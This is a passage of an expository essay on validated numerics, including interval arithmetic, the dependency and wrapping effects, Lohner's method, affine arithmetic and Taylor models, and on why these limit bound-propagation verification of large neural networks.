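# Validated numerics and the scaling of bound propagation to large neural networks

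## What does it mean to bound a network's output, and why are the bounds too wide?

Validated numerics is the branch of numerical analysis that computes results with mathematically guaranteed error bounds. It dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and mathematicians have since used it in proofs. Rump (2010) lists several, including a proof that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, behave chaotically. Bound propagation applies the method to neural networks. Given a region of possible inputs, it computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed anywhere in that region. These limits are correct but very often much wider than the true spread of the outputs, and if they are too wide, they cannot prove anything useful about the network.

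### The verification question

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants. (This is an affine map, though most people in the field just say "linear".) It then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each number in the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

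zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where W is the matrix, b the constants and σ the activation function. The input z₀ might be the pixel values of an image. A very common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network that classifies images has one output for each label and picks the label whose output is largest.

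Nobody can prove that a neural network recognises cats, because nobody can define that task mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that this is why we use a neural network for it in the first place. One can try to prove narrower properties, such as that an aircraft collision-avoidance network always advises turning right when an intruder approaches from the left. Researchers most often study robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

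If a network labels a photograph "stop sign", we can ask whether the label stays the same when every pixel value moves up or down by at most a small amount ε. The images that can result form a perturbation ball around the photograph. This ball is a box with one dimension per pixel value, because each value changes independently. The network is robust at that photograph if it labels every image in the box "stop sign". More generally, Liu and colleagues ask whether a network f maps every input x in a set X to an output f(x) in a set Y of acceptable outputs. Testing can find a counterexample, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the box contains too many images to try.

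Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add one more linear layer to the network, which subtracts the output for each rival label from the output for the correct one. The network is robust at the photograph if none of these margins is negative anywhere in the box. To prove robustness, it is therefore enough to find a guaranteed lower bound of at least zero for each margin.

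### Interval arithmetic and what it guarantees

The oldest way to get such limits is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of numbers. Rump credits Teruo Sunaga as the first to develop it, in a 1956 master's thesis that was written in Japanese and found few readers. Ramon Moore's 1962 doctoral thesis made the method popular. To add two intervals, one adds their lower limits and adds their upper limits, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. For subtraction, the smallest difference is the first lower limit minus the second upper limit, and the largest is the first upper limit minus the second lower limit, so [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [1, 4]. To multiply, one multiplies each limit of the first interval by each limit of the second and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results, so [−1, 2] · [3, 5] = [−5, 10].

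The rules are useful because they satisfy the inclusion property. If x lies in one interval and y in another, then x + y lies in the sum of the intervals, and likewise for the other operations. Because this holds at every step, evaluating a long formula with intervals in place of numbers gives an interval that contains every value the formula can take. This interval is an enclosure, a computed set that is certain to contain every value of the true function on the input region.

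The method needs only two rules to handle a network, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) gives them compactly. The first covers the linear part of a layer. If the incoming box has centre μ and radius r, where r is half the length of each side, the resulting box has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The second rule applies ReLU separately to the box's lower and upper limits. Repeating this from the first layer to the last is called interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Verified SHAP* (2026) counts among the simplest techniques of its kind. IBP also takes little computation, with two matrix multiplications per layer compared with one in an ordinary run of the network.

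The looseness of an enclosure is how much wider it is than the true range, expressed as a difference or a ratio of widths. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) subtracts one from the ratio and gives the result as a percentage, so an enclosure twice as wide as the true range has an overestimation factor of 100%. A loose bound can still be correct. Suppose the smallest margin in the stop-sign box is +1 and the computed lower limit is −3. The limit is correct, since +1 is above −3, but it doesn't establish whether the network is robust. A bound that is correct but too wide to prove anything of interest is called vacuous.

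A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can decide every property given enough time. IBP is sound but not complete, so when it gives a lower limit of −3, it has to return "unknown". *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a robust network that interval arithmetic cannot prove robust. Complete methods exist, but as Szász and colleagues note, the problem they solve is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. This is why researchers are interested in bounds that are quick to compute and may be tight enough.

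### Lost dependencies

If x lies in [0, 1], the subtraction rule bounds x − x by [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], although x − x is always zero. The rule uses only the two intervals, so it has to allow for the first x being 0 while the second is 1. Interval arithmetic treats repeated or related quantities as though they could vary independently, which is known as the dependency problem.

Rump rightly insists that the excess width comes from discarding information, not from intervals as such. If we know only that two numbers each lie between 3.14 and 3.15, their difference could be anything from −0.01 to 0.01, and no arithmetic can narrow that range. If we also know that both numbers are π, the difference is zero. A computation that discards this extra information will give too wide a bound, whether it uses intervals or another kind of set.

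Another example is x(1 − x) on [0, 1], whose true range is [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = 0.5. Both factors lie in [0, 1], so the product rule gives [0, 1], which is four times too wide. Expanding the expression to x − x² gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is eight times too wide. Completing the square gives 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², and the enclosure is exactly [0, 0.25]. The width of the enclosure therefore depends on how the function is written. The last form is exact because x occurs in it only once. Rump states the general theorem that if each variable occurs at most once in an expression, interval evaluation gives the exact range. Rump also says that there seems to be no general recipe for rewriting a function to minimise the excess width.

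Rewriting is unlikely to help with a neural network, because in a fully connected network every input feeds every neuron in the first layer, and every neuron in the second layer takes all of those neurons' outputs as inputs. *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks* (Csendes, 2024) gives about the smallest possible example. Two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output neuron subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but for x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds it by [−1, 1].

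### Re-boxing

Rotation also loosens bounds. If a square with sides of length 1, parallel to the axes, is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that contains it has sides of length √2, the length of the square's diagonal. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, attribute this to boxes having no "orientation", meaning that a list of intervals can describe only a box parallel to the axes. For a rotation by an angle θ, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the factor by which the sides grow as |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is largest at 45 degrees.

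One rotation widens the bounds only modestly. But if the computation then keeps only the box, not the tilted square inside it, and rotates the box by another 45 degrees, the new enclosing box has sides of length 2. The original square has now turned through 90 degrees and would fit exactly into the box it started from. This widening is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs when a computation re-encloses a rotated or sheared set in an upright box at every step.

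IBP does this too. It boxes each layer's output before passing it to the next, and weight matrices often rotate and shear their inputs. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, therefore identify the growth of IBP's bounds with the wrapping effect of the older literature. For two linear layers with no activation function between them, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the tightest possible output box with the one IBP computes. If the input box has radius ε, the tightest box has radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP's has radius |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP's box can be wider because taking the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling. If both matrices are the 45-degree rotation, the radii are ε and 2ε, as with the square. If W₁ copies one input to two neurons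 and W₂ subtracts one from the other, the radii are 0 and 2ε, which is Csendes's example without the ReLUs.

The dependency problem and the wrapping effect are closely related, and Neumaier classes wrapping as a special form of dependence. In a tilted square, the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other, and enclosing the square in a box discards that relation. Both names are still useful, because "dependency" draws attention to a formula in which a quantity occurs more than once, and "wrapping" to the shape of the set that one step passes to the next.

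### Relaxed nonlinearities

For linear layers, using a shape other than a box can eliminate the excess width completely. Krukowski and colleagues adapt affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a centre plus a sum of error terms that different quantities can share. In their example, x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1], and 1 + x + 2y is added to 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic first cancels the shared terms, leaving 2 + z, and so gives the exact answer, [1, 3].

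Activation functions break this. A ReLU neuron whose input is certainly positive passes that input on unchanged, and one whose input is certainly negative or zero outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so the bounds lose no precision. If the bounds leave open whether the neuron is on or off, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls it unstable. The graph of ReLU bends between those bounds, so no linear function can match it exactly. To keep the linear form, a verifier has to replace the graph with a simpler, larger set, which is called a relaxation.

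For an input x between −1 and 1, a natural relaxation of ReLU is the strip between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 0.5. The strip contains the whole graph of ReLU, but at x = 0 it allows any output from 0 to 0.5, while the true output is 0. This slack also widens the bounds on x − ReLU(x), whose true range is [−1, 0]. Plain intervals give [−1, 1] − [0, 1] = [−2, 1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The strip gives [−1, 0.5], which is 1.5 times as wide. Tracking how the output depends on x halves the width, and the remaining excess comes only from the relaxation.

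Lost dependencies, re-boxing and relaxed nonlinearities are the three sources of looseness in bound propagation, and they make one another worse. Wide intervals from the early layers are more likely to contain zero, which makes more neurons unstable and requires more relaxation in later layers. Csendes measured how interval width affects stability in a small network with 128 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. With intervals of width 0.1, 9,178 test images had at least one unstable neuron. The count fell to 2,389 at width 0.01, 310 at 0.001 and 32 at 0.0001.

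The examples above assume exact arithmetic, so rounding does not explain why their bounds are too wide. Real implementations stay correct by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. In standard double precision, this adds a relative error of about one part in 10¹⁶ per operation, whereas two rotations of a square widened the bounds by a factor of 2. Csendes calls the effect of this outward rounding "usually negligible", though Neumaier warns that wrapping can magnify even tiny rounding errors until the result is meaningless. Szász and colleagues raise a separate concern about soundness rather than looseness, which is that the program that actually runs may not match the real-number network that a verifier analyses.

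### Why size matters

The rule for a linear layer multiplies the incoming radius by |W|. If every side of the incoming box is three times too long, the rule makes every side of the outgoing box three times longer than necessary, and the layer may add looseness of its own. Excess width therefore tends to multiply from layer to layer.

A nonlinear function can shrink an excess as well as pass it on. Rump compares two formulas on the interval [0, 4] that are identical except that one applies a sine where the other applies a hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. In both, the dependency problem inflates the argument of that function from about [−0.13, 2.67] to [−4, 32]. Because the sine always stays within [−1, 1], the first formula ends with a tolerable bound of [−1.51, 1.21], against a true range of about [−0.30, 0.57]. The second ends with an upper bound of nearly 4 × 10¹³, although its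 true maximum is 6.72. ReLU can also remove excess, because when the interval entering it is entirely negative, the output is exactly zero.

Tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition of the international competition for neural network verification, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). Yet in 2024 Csendes described a language model of some 110 million parameters as "obviously out of reach for verification", and today's leading models are far larger.

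If looseness multiplies from layer to layer, whether better methods can keep up as models grow depends largely on what they improve. If each layer widens the bounds by a factor of √2, as in the example of the rotated square, making the final bounds a million times tighter allows only about 40 more layers before the bounds are as loose as they were. A method that instead reduces the factor per layer to 1.01 could keep the bounds less than three times too wide after a hundred layers.

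## How fast did guaranteed bounds widen in classical numerical problems?

Numerical analysts simulating motion saw bounds widen by a factor of √2 per step long before anyone propagated intervals through a neural network. A program that follows a moving body with guaranteed bounds carries a set of possible states through many small steps, and if it uses plain intervals, it encloses that set in a box after every step. A weight oscillating on a frictionless spring is about the simplest case. Plotted as position against velocity, in suitable units, its state moves around a circle at constant speed. A small square of possible starting states moves around with it, keeps its size and shape, and returns to its starting position after one full oscillation.

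### The cost of one full turn

If the program takes eight steps per swing, each step turns the square by 45 degrees, and the axis-aligned box that encloses the result has sides √2 times longer. After one swing the sides have grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, although the true set is exactly the square the program started from. After five swings the factor is 16⁵, a little over a million.

Smaller steps normally make a simulation more accurate, so one might try taking more of them. This makes the bounds worse. For a turn by an angle α of up to 90 degrees, the growth factor cos α + sin α has the square 1 + sin 2α. With N steps to a full turn, α is 2π/N, and the whole turn multiplies the sides by

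(cos α + sin α)^N = (1 + sin(4π/N))^(N/2).

Sixteen steps give a factor of 72, thirty-two give 178, and 360 steps of one degree give 480. When N is large, the sine nearly equals its argument, so the expression approaches (1 + 4π/N)^(N/2), which tends to e^(2π), or about 535. Each one-degree turn lengthens the sides by only 1.7%, but the increases compound over the 360 turns in a full circle. Krukowski and colleagues describe the same behaviour in solvers for differential equations, where shorter time steps increase the overestimation.

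Bounds can widen quickly even when the starting set is narrow. Rump (1999), in *Verified Solution of Large Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, starts from the number 1 and repeatedly multiplies by a complex number that rotates the result by 45 degrees. The only initial uncertainty comes from rounding 1/√2. A hundred steps multiply that uncertainty by (√2)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ (the paper prints 10¹⁶), so an error in the sixteenth decimal place grows to roughly a tenth.

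### Other matrices

Neumaier works out the rate of widening for any process that repeats one linear step, y → Ay + b. Each step multiplies the true errors by A and the radii of the boxes by |A|. So in the long run, the true set grows at a rate given by the largest absolute value of A's eigenvalues, and the boxes grow at a rate given by the largest eigenvalue of |A|. For the 45-degree rotation, these rates are 1 and √2. If A has no negative entries, A equals |A|, so the boxes grow at the same rate as the true set.

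The gap can be much larger than √2. One of Neumaier's examples uses a matrix A with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so true errors eventually double at each step. Both rows of |A| sum to 10, so the boxes grow tenfold per step. Starting from an uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁵, the true states stay within 0.002 of a fixed point for 35 steps, but the error box reaches a width of about 1 after 15. IBP follows the same rule, but with a different matrix at each layer.

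The bounds also widen when the matrix changes at each step. In an experiment in Rump's 2010 survey, a program multiplies a random 3 × 3 matrix by successive new random matrices in interval arithmetic. All the matrices are exact, so rounding is again the only source of error. As a rule of thumb, the relative error doubles with each factor, and after about 50 factors the bounds contain no correct digits.

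Lost dependencies can even turn a convergent method into a divergent one. Newton's method finds √2 by repeatedly replacing x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x), and from any start between 1 and 2 it has 16 correct digits after at most five rounds. Rump ran the same formula on the interval [1.4, 1.5]. The true set of results after one round is only about 0.0025 wide, because the formula pulls every starting point towards √2. The computed interval was 0.20 wide, twice the width of the starting interval. After five rounds it was [−12.2, 8.5]. The cause is that x occurs three times in the formula. (A version that Moore described in 1966, which evaluates part of the formula at a single point, does converge.)

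### Interval Gaussian elimination

The best-documented failure concerns systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a matrix with n rows and n columns. Gaussian elimination is the standard way to solve them. It subtracts multiples of the first row from the rows below, so that the first column becomes zero there, then does the same with the second row and column, and continues until it has a triangular matrix from which the unknowns follow one at a time. At step k, each entry Aᵢⱼ below row k and to the right of column k becomes

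Aᵢⱼ − φᵢAₖⱼ, with φᵢ = Aᵢₖ/Aₖₖ.

Interval Gaussian elimination replaces each of these operations with its interval counterpart. The result is guaranteed to contain the true solution as long as the program never divides by an interval containing zero.

Subtracting intervals adds their radii, so the new entry's radius is at least the old radius plus |φᵢ| times the radius of Aₖⱼ. The entry in the bottom right corner goes through n − 1 such updates, and each uses numbers that earlier updates computed from the same data. Their errors are related and could partly cancel, but the interval rule again replaces the multipliers with their absolute values. Neumaier counts this as a form of wrapping. One can write all the steps of a process like y → Ay + b as a single triangular system, and the widening of the boxes then appears as rapid growth of the interval radii during elimination.

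Rump tested the method on 100 random matrices of each size. At each step, he chose the row whose leading interval had the largest minimum distance from zero. The relative error below is the radius of the last diagonal entry divided by its midpoint. A run failed if a diagonal interval contained zero.

| Rows | Random matrices: relative error | Failed | Random orthogonal matrices: relative error | Failed |
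|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0% |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0% |
| 50 | 0.049 | 2% | 0.00044 | 0% |
| 60 | 0.66 | 96% | 0.14 | 4% |
| 70 | none | 100% | none | 100% |

Between 10 and 50 rows, the error on ordinary random matrices grows by a factor of about 1.4 × 10¹¹, or 1.9 for each additional row. At that rate, doubling the number of digits by adding another 16 decimal places would only delay the breakdown by fewer than 60 rows.

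Interval Gaussian elimination can break down even when the equations are not very sensitive to small errors in the data. The condition number measures how much a system magnifies such errors, whatever method is used to solve it. Orthogonal matrices, which include rotations, have the best possible condition number, 1, but the method also fails on them at 70 rows. In the 1999 paper, Rump used matrices with entries spread evenly between −1 and 1 and condition numbers below 1,000. The method broke down at 60 rows, which Rump blames on "the mere number of operations". Rump also tested interval Cholesky decomposition, a relative of Gaussian elimination for symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. On one family of banded matrices, the radius grows from 7 × 10⁻¹³ at 10 rows to 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 30, and the method breaks down at 40.

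Rump also uses a statistical model of the multipliers φ to give a theoretical reason to expect this on random matrices. The model gives a rough lower limit on how much the elimination magnifies an initial radius: a factor of 100 at 20 rows, 1.4 × 10¹⁰ at 100, and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ at 170. The last factor is too large for double precision, but the table shows that the elimination actually breaks down with far fewer rows.

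The method does work on some classes of matrix, including diagonally dominant matrices and M-matrices. In a diagonally dominant matrix, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row combined. M-matrices often arise when engineers divide a heat-flow or similar problem into a grid. They have the form cI − B, where I is the identity matrix, B has no negative entries, and c exceeds the absolute value of every eigenvalue of B. The off-diagonal entries of an M-matrix are all zero or negative, and they remain so during elimination. Each update to one of these entries therefore combines numbers of the same sign, and Rump attributes the method's success on M-matrices to this lack of harmful cancellation. Weight matrices in ordinary neural networks freely mix positive and negative entries, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid cancellation in the same way.

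Even when interval Gaussian elimination succeeded in Rump's tests, it took about 170 to 500 times as long as the ordinary version, largely because it constantly checks signs and switches rounding direction. Preconditioning, which first multiplies the system by an approximate inverse of its matrix, avoids the blow-up for many much larger dense systems.

### How much smaller regions help

Bounds also tighten as the input region shrinks, and numerical analysts classify methods by how quickly. Neumaier defines a method as having approximation order s if, on any box with sides no longer than ε, the computed width exceeds the true width by at most Cε^s. The constant C may depend on the function but not on the box. Plain interval evaluation usually has order 1 and the mean value form has order 2, so halving ε halves the limit on the excess for the first method and quarters it for the second.

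The mean value form encloses f on an interval X with midpoint m by

f(m) + f′(X)(X − m),

where f′(X) is an interval containing every slope of f on X. If the slope were constant, the formula would be exact. Its excess comes from the spread of slopes, which shrinks in proportion to X, multiplied by X − m, which shrinks in proportion too.

The expression x − x² shows the difference between plain interval evaluation and the mean value form. On the interval from 0.25 − r to 0.25 + r, with r no larger than 0.25, the true range has width r. Plain evaluation adds the widths of the two terms and gives 2r + r = 3r, an excess of 2r. The slope lies between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 + 2r, so the mean value form gives a width of r + 4r², an excess of 4r². At r = 0.25, plain evaluation gives a width of 0.75 and the mean value form gives 0.5, while the true width is 0.25. At r = 0.01, plain evaluation still gives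 three times the true width, but the mean value form is only 4% too wide.

An order describes only small regions. Rump measured both methods on the two formulas from the previous section that are identical except that one uses a sine and the other a hyperbolic sine. The table gives the computed width divided by the true width for intervals centred at 2.

| Half-width of the interval | Sine, plain | Sine, mean value | Hyperbolic sine, plain | Hyperbolic sine, mean value |
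|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.86 | 1.00 | 6.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.86 | 1.21 | 6.34 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 5.81 | 3.56 | 7.15 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | 18.1 | 89 | 778 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2,041 | 5.6 × 10¹² | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The mean value form is practically exact on the narrowest intervals, while plain evaluation gives bounds about six times too wide however small the interval is. On the widest intervals, the mean value form gives bounds at least several hundred times wider than plain evaluation does, because a wide interval can include extreme slopes and the formula multiplies them by the full width. The mean value form is therefore the better method only when the interval is already small relative to the scale on which the function varies.

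If the region is too large, one can cut it into pieces, bound each piece and take the union. In one dimension this takes little computation. To bound the hyperbolic-sine formula on [0, 4], Rump's program repeatedly halves the interval, but stops dividing a piece once the sign of the slope proves that the function only rises or only falls there, because the endpoints then give the exact range. Ten levels of halving reduce the upper bound from nearly 4 × 10¹³ to 6.83, close to the true maximum of 6.72. This takes 159 function evaluations, whereas cutting the whole interval equally finely would produce 1,024 pieces.

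The number of pieces grows exponentially with dimension. Halving every side of a square gives four smaller squares, halving every side of a cube gives eight smaller cubes, and halving every side of an n-dimensional box gives 2ⁿ smaller boxes. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so a single halving of every side produces about 10²³⁶ boxes. To make the excess K times smaller by uniform cutting, a first-order method needs about Kⁿ pieces. A second-order method needs fewer, about K^(n/2), but the number still grows exponentially with n. For a hundredfold improvement in ten dimensions, the first-order method needs about 10²⁰ pieces and the second-order method about 10¹⁰.

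Programs can save effort by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. They still tend to have trouble near a minimum or maximum, where the true range is very small. For x − x² on an interval of half-width r around its maximum at 0.5, the true range has width r² and the mean value form gives 4r², which is four times too wide at every scale. As a result, a program searching for the minimum of a function is left with many tiny boxes around the answer that it can neither accept nor discard. Neumaier reports an analysis of this "cluster effect" by Kearfott and Du. With a second-order method, the number of leftover boxes hardly depends on their size, but it is exponential in the dimension. Avoiding the effect requires a method of order 3, and even that fails if the minimum is sufficiently ill-conditioned.

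### What NP-hardness rules out

Methods of order 3 exist, but nobody has one that needs little computation in many dimensions, because computing exact ranges is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size would also give similarly fast algorithms for a large family of difficult combinatorial problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

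Computing the exact range of a quadratic polynomial over a box is NP-hard, because a method for doing so would also solve the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. That problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To express it as a polynomial, we give each point i a variable xᵢ between 0 and 1 and add the term xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ for every edge between points i and j. When the variables are all 0 or 1, a term equals 1 if its two points are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. The sum is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum over the box occurs at a corner, where every variable is 0 or 1. The upper end of the polynomial's range is therefore the size of the largest cut.

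A triangle shows where an easily computed bound loses information. Each edge contributes a term that can reach 1, so adding the terms' separate ranges gives an upper bound of 3. But two groups can separate at most two of the three edges, so one has to consider the terms together to find that the true maximum is 2.

Neumaier cites a result by Kreinovich that even estimating a range over a box of width ε to an accuracy of order ε² is NP-hard. The mean value form overestimates the range by an amount that also shrinks like ε², but with a constant that depends on the function and may be large. A third-order method's error would fall below any fixed multiple of ε² on small enough boxes, which is why Neumaier thinks simple methods are unlikely to reach order 3.

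The second classical hardness result concerns linear systems Ax = b with uncertain data. If each entry of A and b can lie anywhere in a given interval, the possible solutions x form a set, and the problem is to find the smallest box around it. Rump credits Kreinovich, Lakeyev and Noskov (1993) and Rohn (1994) with proving that this is NP-hard, even to limited precision. Linear programming can efficiently find the smallest box around the solutions with any one pattern of signs, because those solutions form a region with flat faces. But n unknowns have 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, and the set can contain solutions with every one of them.

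These hardness results concern the worst case. If the common expectation is right, they rule out a method that is both fast and exact on every input, but they don't show how often hard inputs occur. Rump mentions an algorithm by Jansson that computes the smallest box exactly and takes exponential time only in bad cases. Fast methods can also give tight bounds. On random systems of up to 1,000 equations, Rump compared the box from a fast method that uses preconditioning with an inner box, which the smallest box must contain. With a relative uncertainty of about 10⁻⁶ in the matrix entries, the inner box was at least 95% as wide as the outer one, so the fast method was nearly optimal. At 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 equations, the figure fell to 64%. At 10⁻⁴, the method failed for 500 or more equations, presumably because some matrices within the intervals had no inverse.

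Wide uncertainties can make the fast method's bounds much too wide even on a tiny problem. In a system of three equations where every off-diagonal entry may lie between 0 and 2, the smallest box containing all solutions extends to ±1.76 in each direction, but the fast method gives ±8.67. This smallest box is easy to compute here because three unknowns have only eight sign patterns.

Bounds can also become useless on an easy problem because of the way the program computes them. Interval Gaussian elimination broke down at 60 or 70 rows on random systems that had exact entries and a single solution. Ordinary elimination solves such a system with n rows in a number of operations proportional to n³.

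## Which remedies worked in validated numerics, and under what conditions?

Numerical analysts found two ways around these failures. One is to pass a tighter enclosure than an axis-aligned box from each step to the next. The other is to compute an answer in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and use guaranteed bounds only to check it. For linear systems, interval Gaussian elimination broke down at about 60 rows, while checking afterwards works on some systems with 100,000 unknowns.

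### Lohner's moving frame

The box around a rotating square grows only because its sides have to stay parallel to the axes. Rudolf Lohner's method keeps the box but lets its axes turn. The program stores the set of possible states as

c + Qr,

where c is the centre, the columns of Q are the directions of the box's axes, and r is any vector in a box around zero. One step y → Ay + b moves the centre to Ac + b and turns the axes into the columns of AQ. The obvious idea is to take AQ as the new axes and leave the box alone. This is the parallelepiped method, and on the rotating square it is exact apart from the small truncation and rounding errors that each step adds.

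Those small errors can make the method break down. The program has to express them in the new axes, which requires the inverse of AQ. If A stretches some directions more than others, the axes gradually become almost parallel and the set becomes long and thin. It then has to grow enormously to cover even a tiny error box that lies across it. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, call breakdown of this method "a rule rather than an exception".

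Lohner's QR method factorises AQ into Q′R, where the columns of Q′ are perpendicular and R is triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. Q′ supplies the new axes, which cannot close up. The new radii are |R| times the old ones, plus |Q′ᵀ| times the new errors. (Lohner also sorts the columns of AQ by length beforehand, so that the longest side of the new box follows the longest side of the old set.)

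This rule still takes absolute values, but they do less harm because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, and removing the signs leaves their sizes unchanged. Take the matrix from the previous section with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), for which true errors eventually double at each step while upright boxes grow tenfold. Under Lohner's method the axes approach fixed directions and R approaches, apart from signs, the matrix with rows (2, 10.1) and (0, 0.5), so the boxes also eventually double at each step. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives a bound by Nedialkov and Jackson for applying the same diagonalisable matrix n times. The initial width grows by a factor of at most κρⁿ, where ρ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue and κ depends only on the eigenvectors.

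That bound assumes the same matrix at every step, but a neural network has a different one at each layer. *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) reports that experts regard Lohner's method as the best remedy for wrapping, but adds that nobody has studied the complexity and numerical behaviour of these repeated transformations in general. Multiplying and factorising n × n matrices also takes work proportional to n³ per step, compared with n² for plain boxes. Enclosing the first derivatives as well adds more work, because it turns n equations into n(n + 1) by the count in *Cʳ-Lohner algorithm* (2007), or 10,100 equations for 100 variables.

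The method can fail even on a two-dimensional problem that looks harmless. Neumaier describes a system whose orbits are all periodic, some of them passing close to an unstable point. Lohner's program, AWA, kept an accuracy of 0.01 for about 20 periods on an orbit that started at a distance of 2⁻⁸ from that point, but for only about one period when the starting distance was 2⁻¹⁶.

### Affine arithmetic

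As the first section explained, affine arithmetic lets quantities share error terms, which makes linear steps exact apart from rounding. In symbols, it writes each quantity as

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₖεₖ,

where every εᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. For a nonlinear operation, the program chooses a linear approximation, bounds its error over the current range, and adds that bound as a new term with an ε of its own.

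For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the factors are 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and 0.5 − 0.5ε₁. In their product, the two terms in ε₁ cancel. The program replaces the remaining −0.25ε₁² with 0.25ε₂, which gives [0, 0.5]. This is twice as wide as the true range, while plain intervals gave four times the true width. On the smaller interval from 0.25 − r to 0.25 + r, the same steps give a width of r + 2r², and the true width is r. The linear part is exact, and the excess of 2r² shrinks with the square of the interval's width.

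Each nonlinear operation lengthens the list of terms, and every later linear operation must update the whole list. Programs can merge small terms to save work, but merging discards the correlations that those terms recorded. Geometrically, the terms describe a zonotope, a shape that network verifiers also use. In 2002, Neumaier could not yet judge affine arithmetic because published work had compared it only with naive intervals, not with better methods such as the mean value form. But he thought that Kühn's technique, which uses zonotopes, held "the best promise" of those available against wrapping.

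### Taylor models and the dispute over wrapping

A Taylor model replaces the linear expression with a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval, the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. On the interval [−ln 2, ln 2], Neher and colleagues write eˣ as 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112] and cos x as 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]. To multiply the two, a program multiplies the polynomials, keeps the terms up to degree 2 and adds bounds on all other terms to the remainder. The x² terms cancel, leaving 1 + x + [−0.295, 0.485].

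Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino popularised these models from 1996, although Neumaier traces the idea back to computer-assisted proofs of the early 1980s. They are at their best when large terms cancel. Neumaier's example is

1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²),

which is always zero. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, plain intervals give a radius of 0.11 and a first-order centred form gives 0.04. A Taylor model of degree 3 gives about 0.0002.

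Without cancellation the gain can be slight, and on a wide region a higher degree may loosen the bound. The function 1/(1 + x + 100x²) has a true range of width 0.53 on the same interval. Plain interval arithmetic gives a width of 0.63, and the centred form gives 2.2. Taylor models give looser bounds as the degree rises, because the Taylor series diverges at the ends of the interval. Neumaier considers Taylor models suited to complicated functions whose inputs vary by up to a few percent, or somewhat more in certain cases.

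A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. With three variables and degree 12, there are 455. With 784 variables, one for each pixel of a small greyscale image, even degree 3 requires about 81 million coefficients for each quantity the program tracks. Berz's group wrote that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse". Neumaier replied that in early tests on global optimisation, Taylor models seemed to delay the curse "very little".

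The sharper dispute was about wrapping. Berz claimed a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect" in differential equations, and Neumaier called the claim unfounded. Neumaier argued that the polynomial follows the initial set without wrapping it, but the remainder is still an axis-aligned box that starts smaller and widens as fast as any other. If the remainder starts at 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻³, a rotation by 45 degrees per step widens it to about 10⁻³ in 80 steps.

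Berz and Makino used two techniques to control the remainder. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial part until it covers the remainder, which the program then resets to zero. Preconditioning splits the model into two parts so that the next step starts from a well-shaped set, for instance a box with Lohner's perpendicular axes. Neher and colleagues compared all these versions on three linear systems of three equations each. The starting intervals were 0.002 wide, and the programs had to follow the solutions up to time 100. In the table, "tight" means a final width of at most about 0.003.

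| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright boxes | tight | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped | stopped at 52.6 | tight | stopped at 75.2 |
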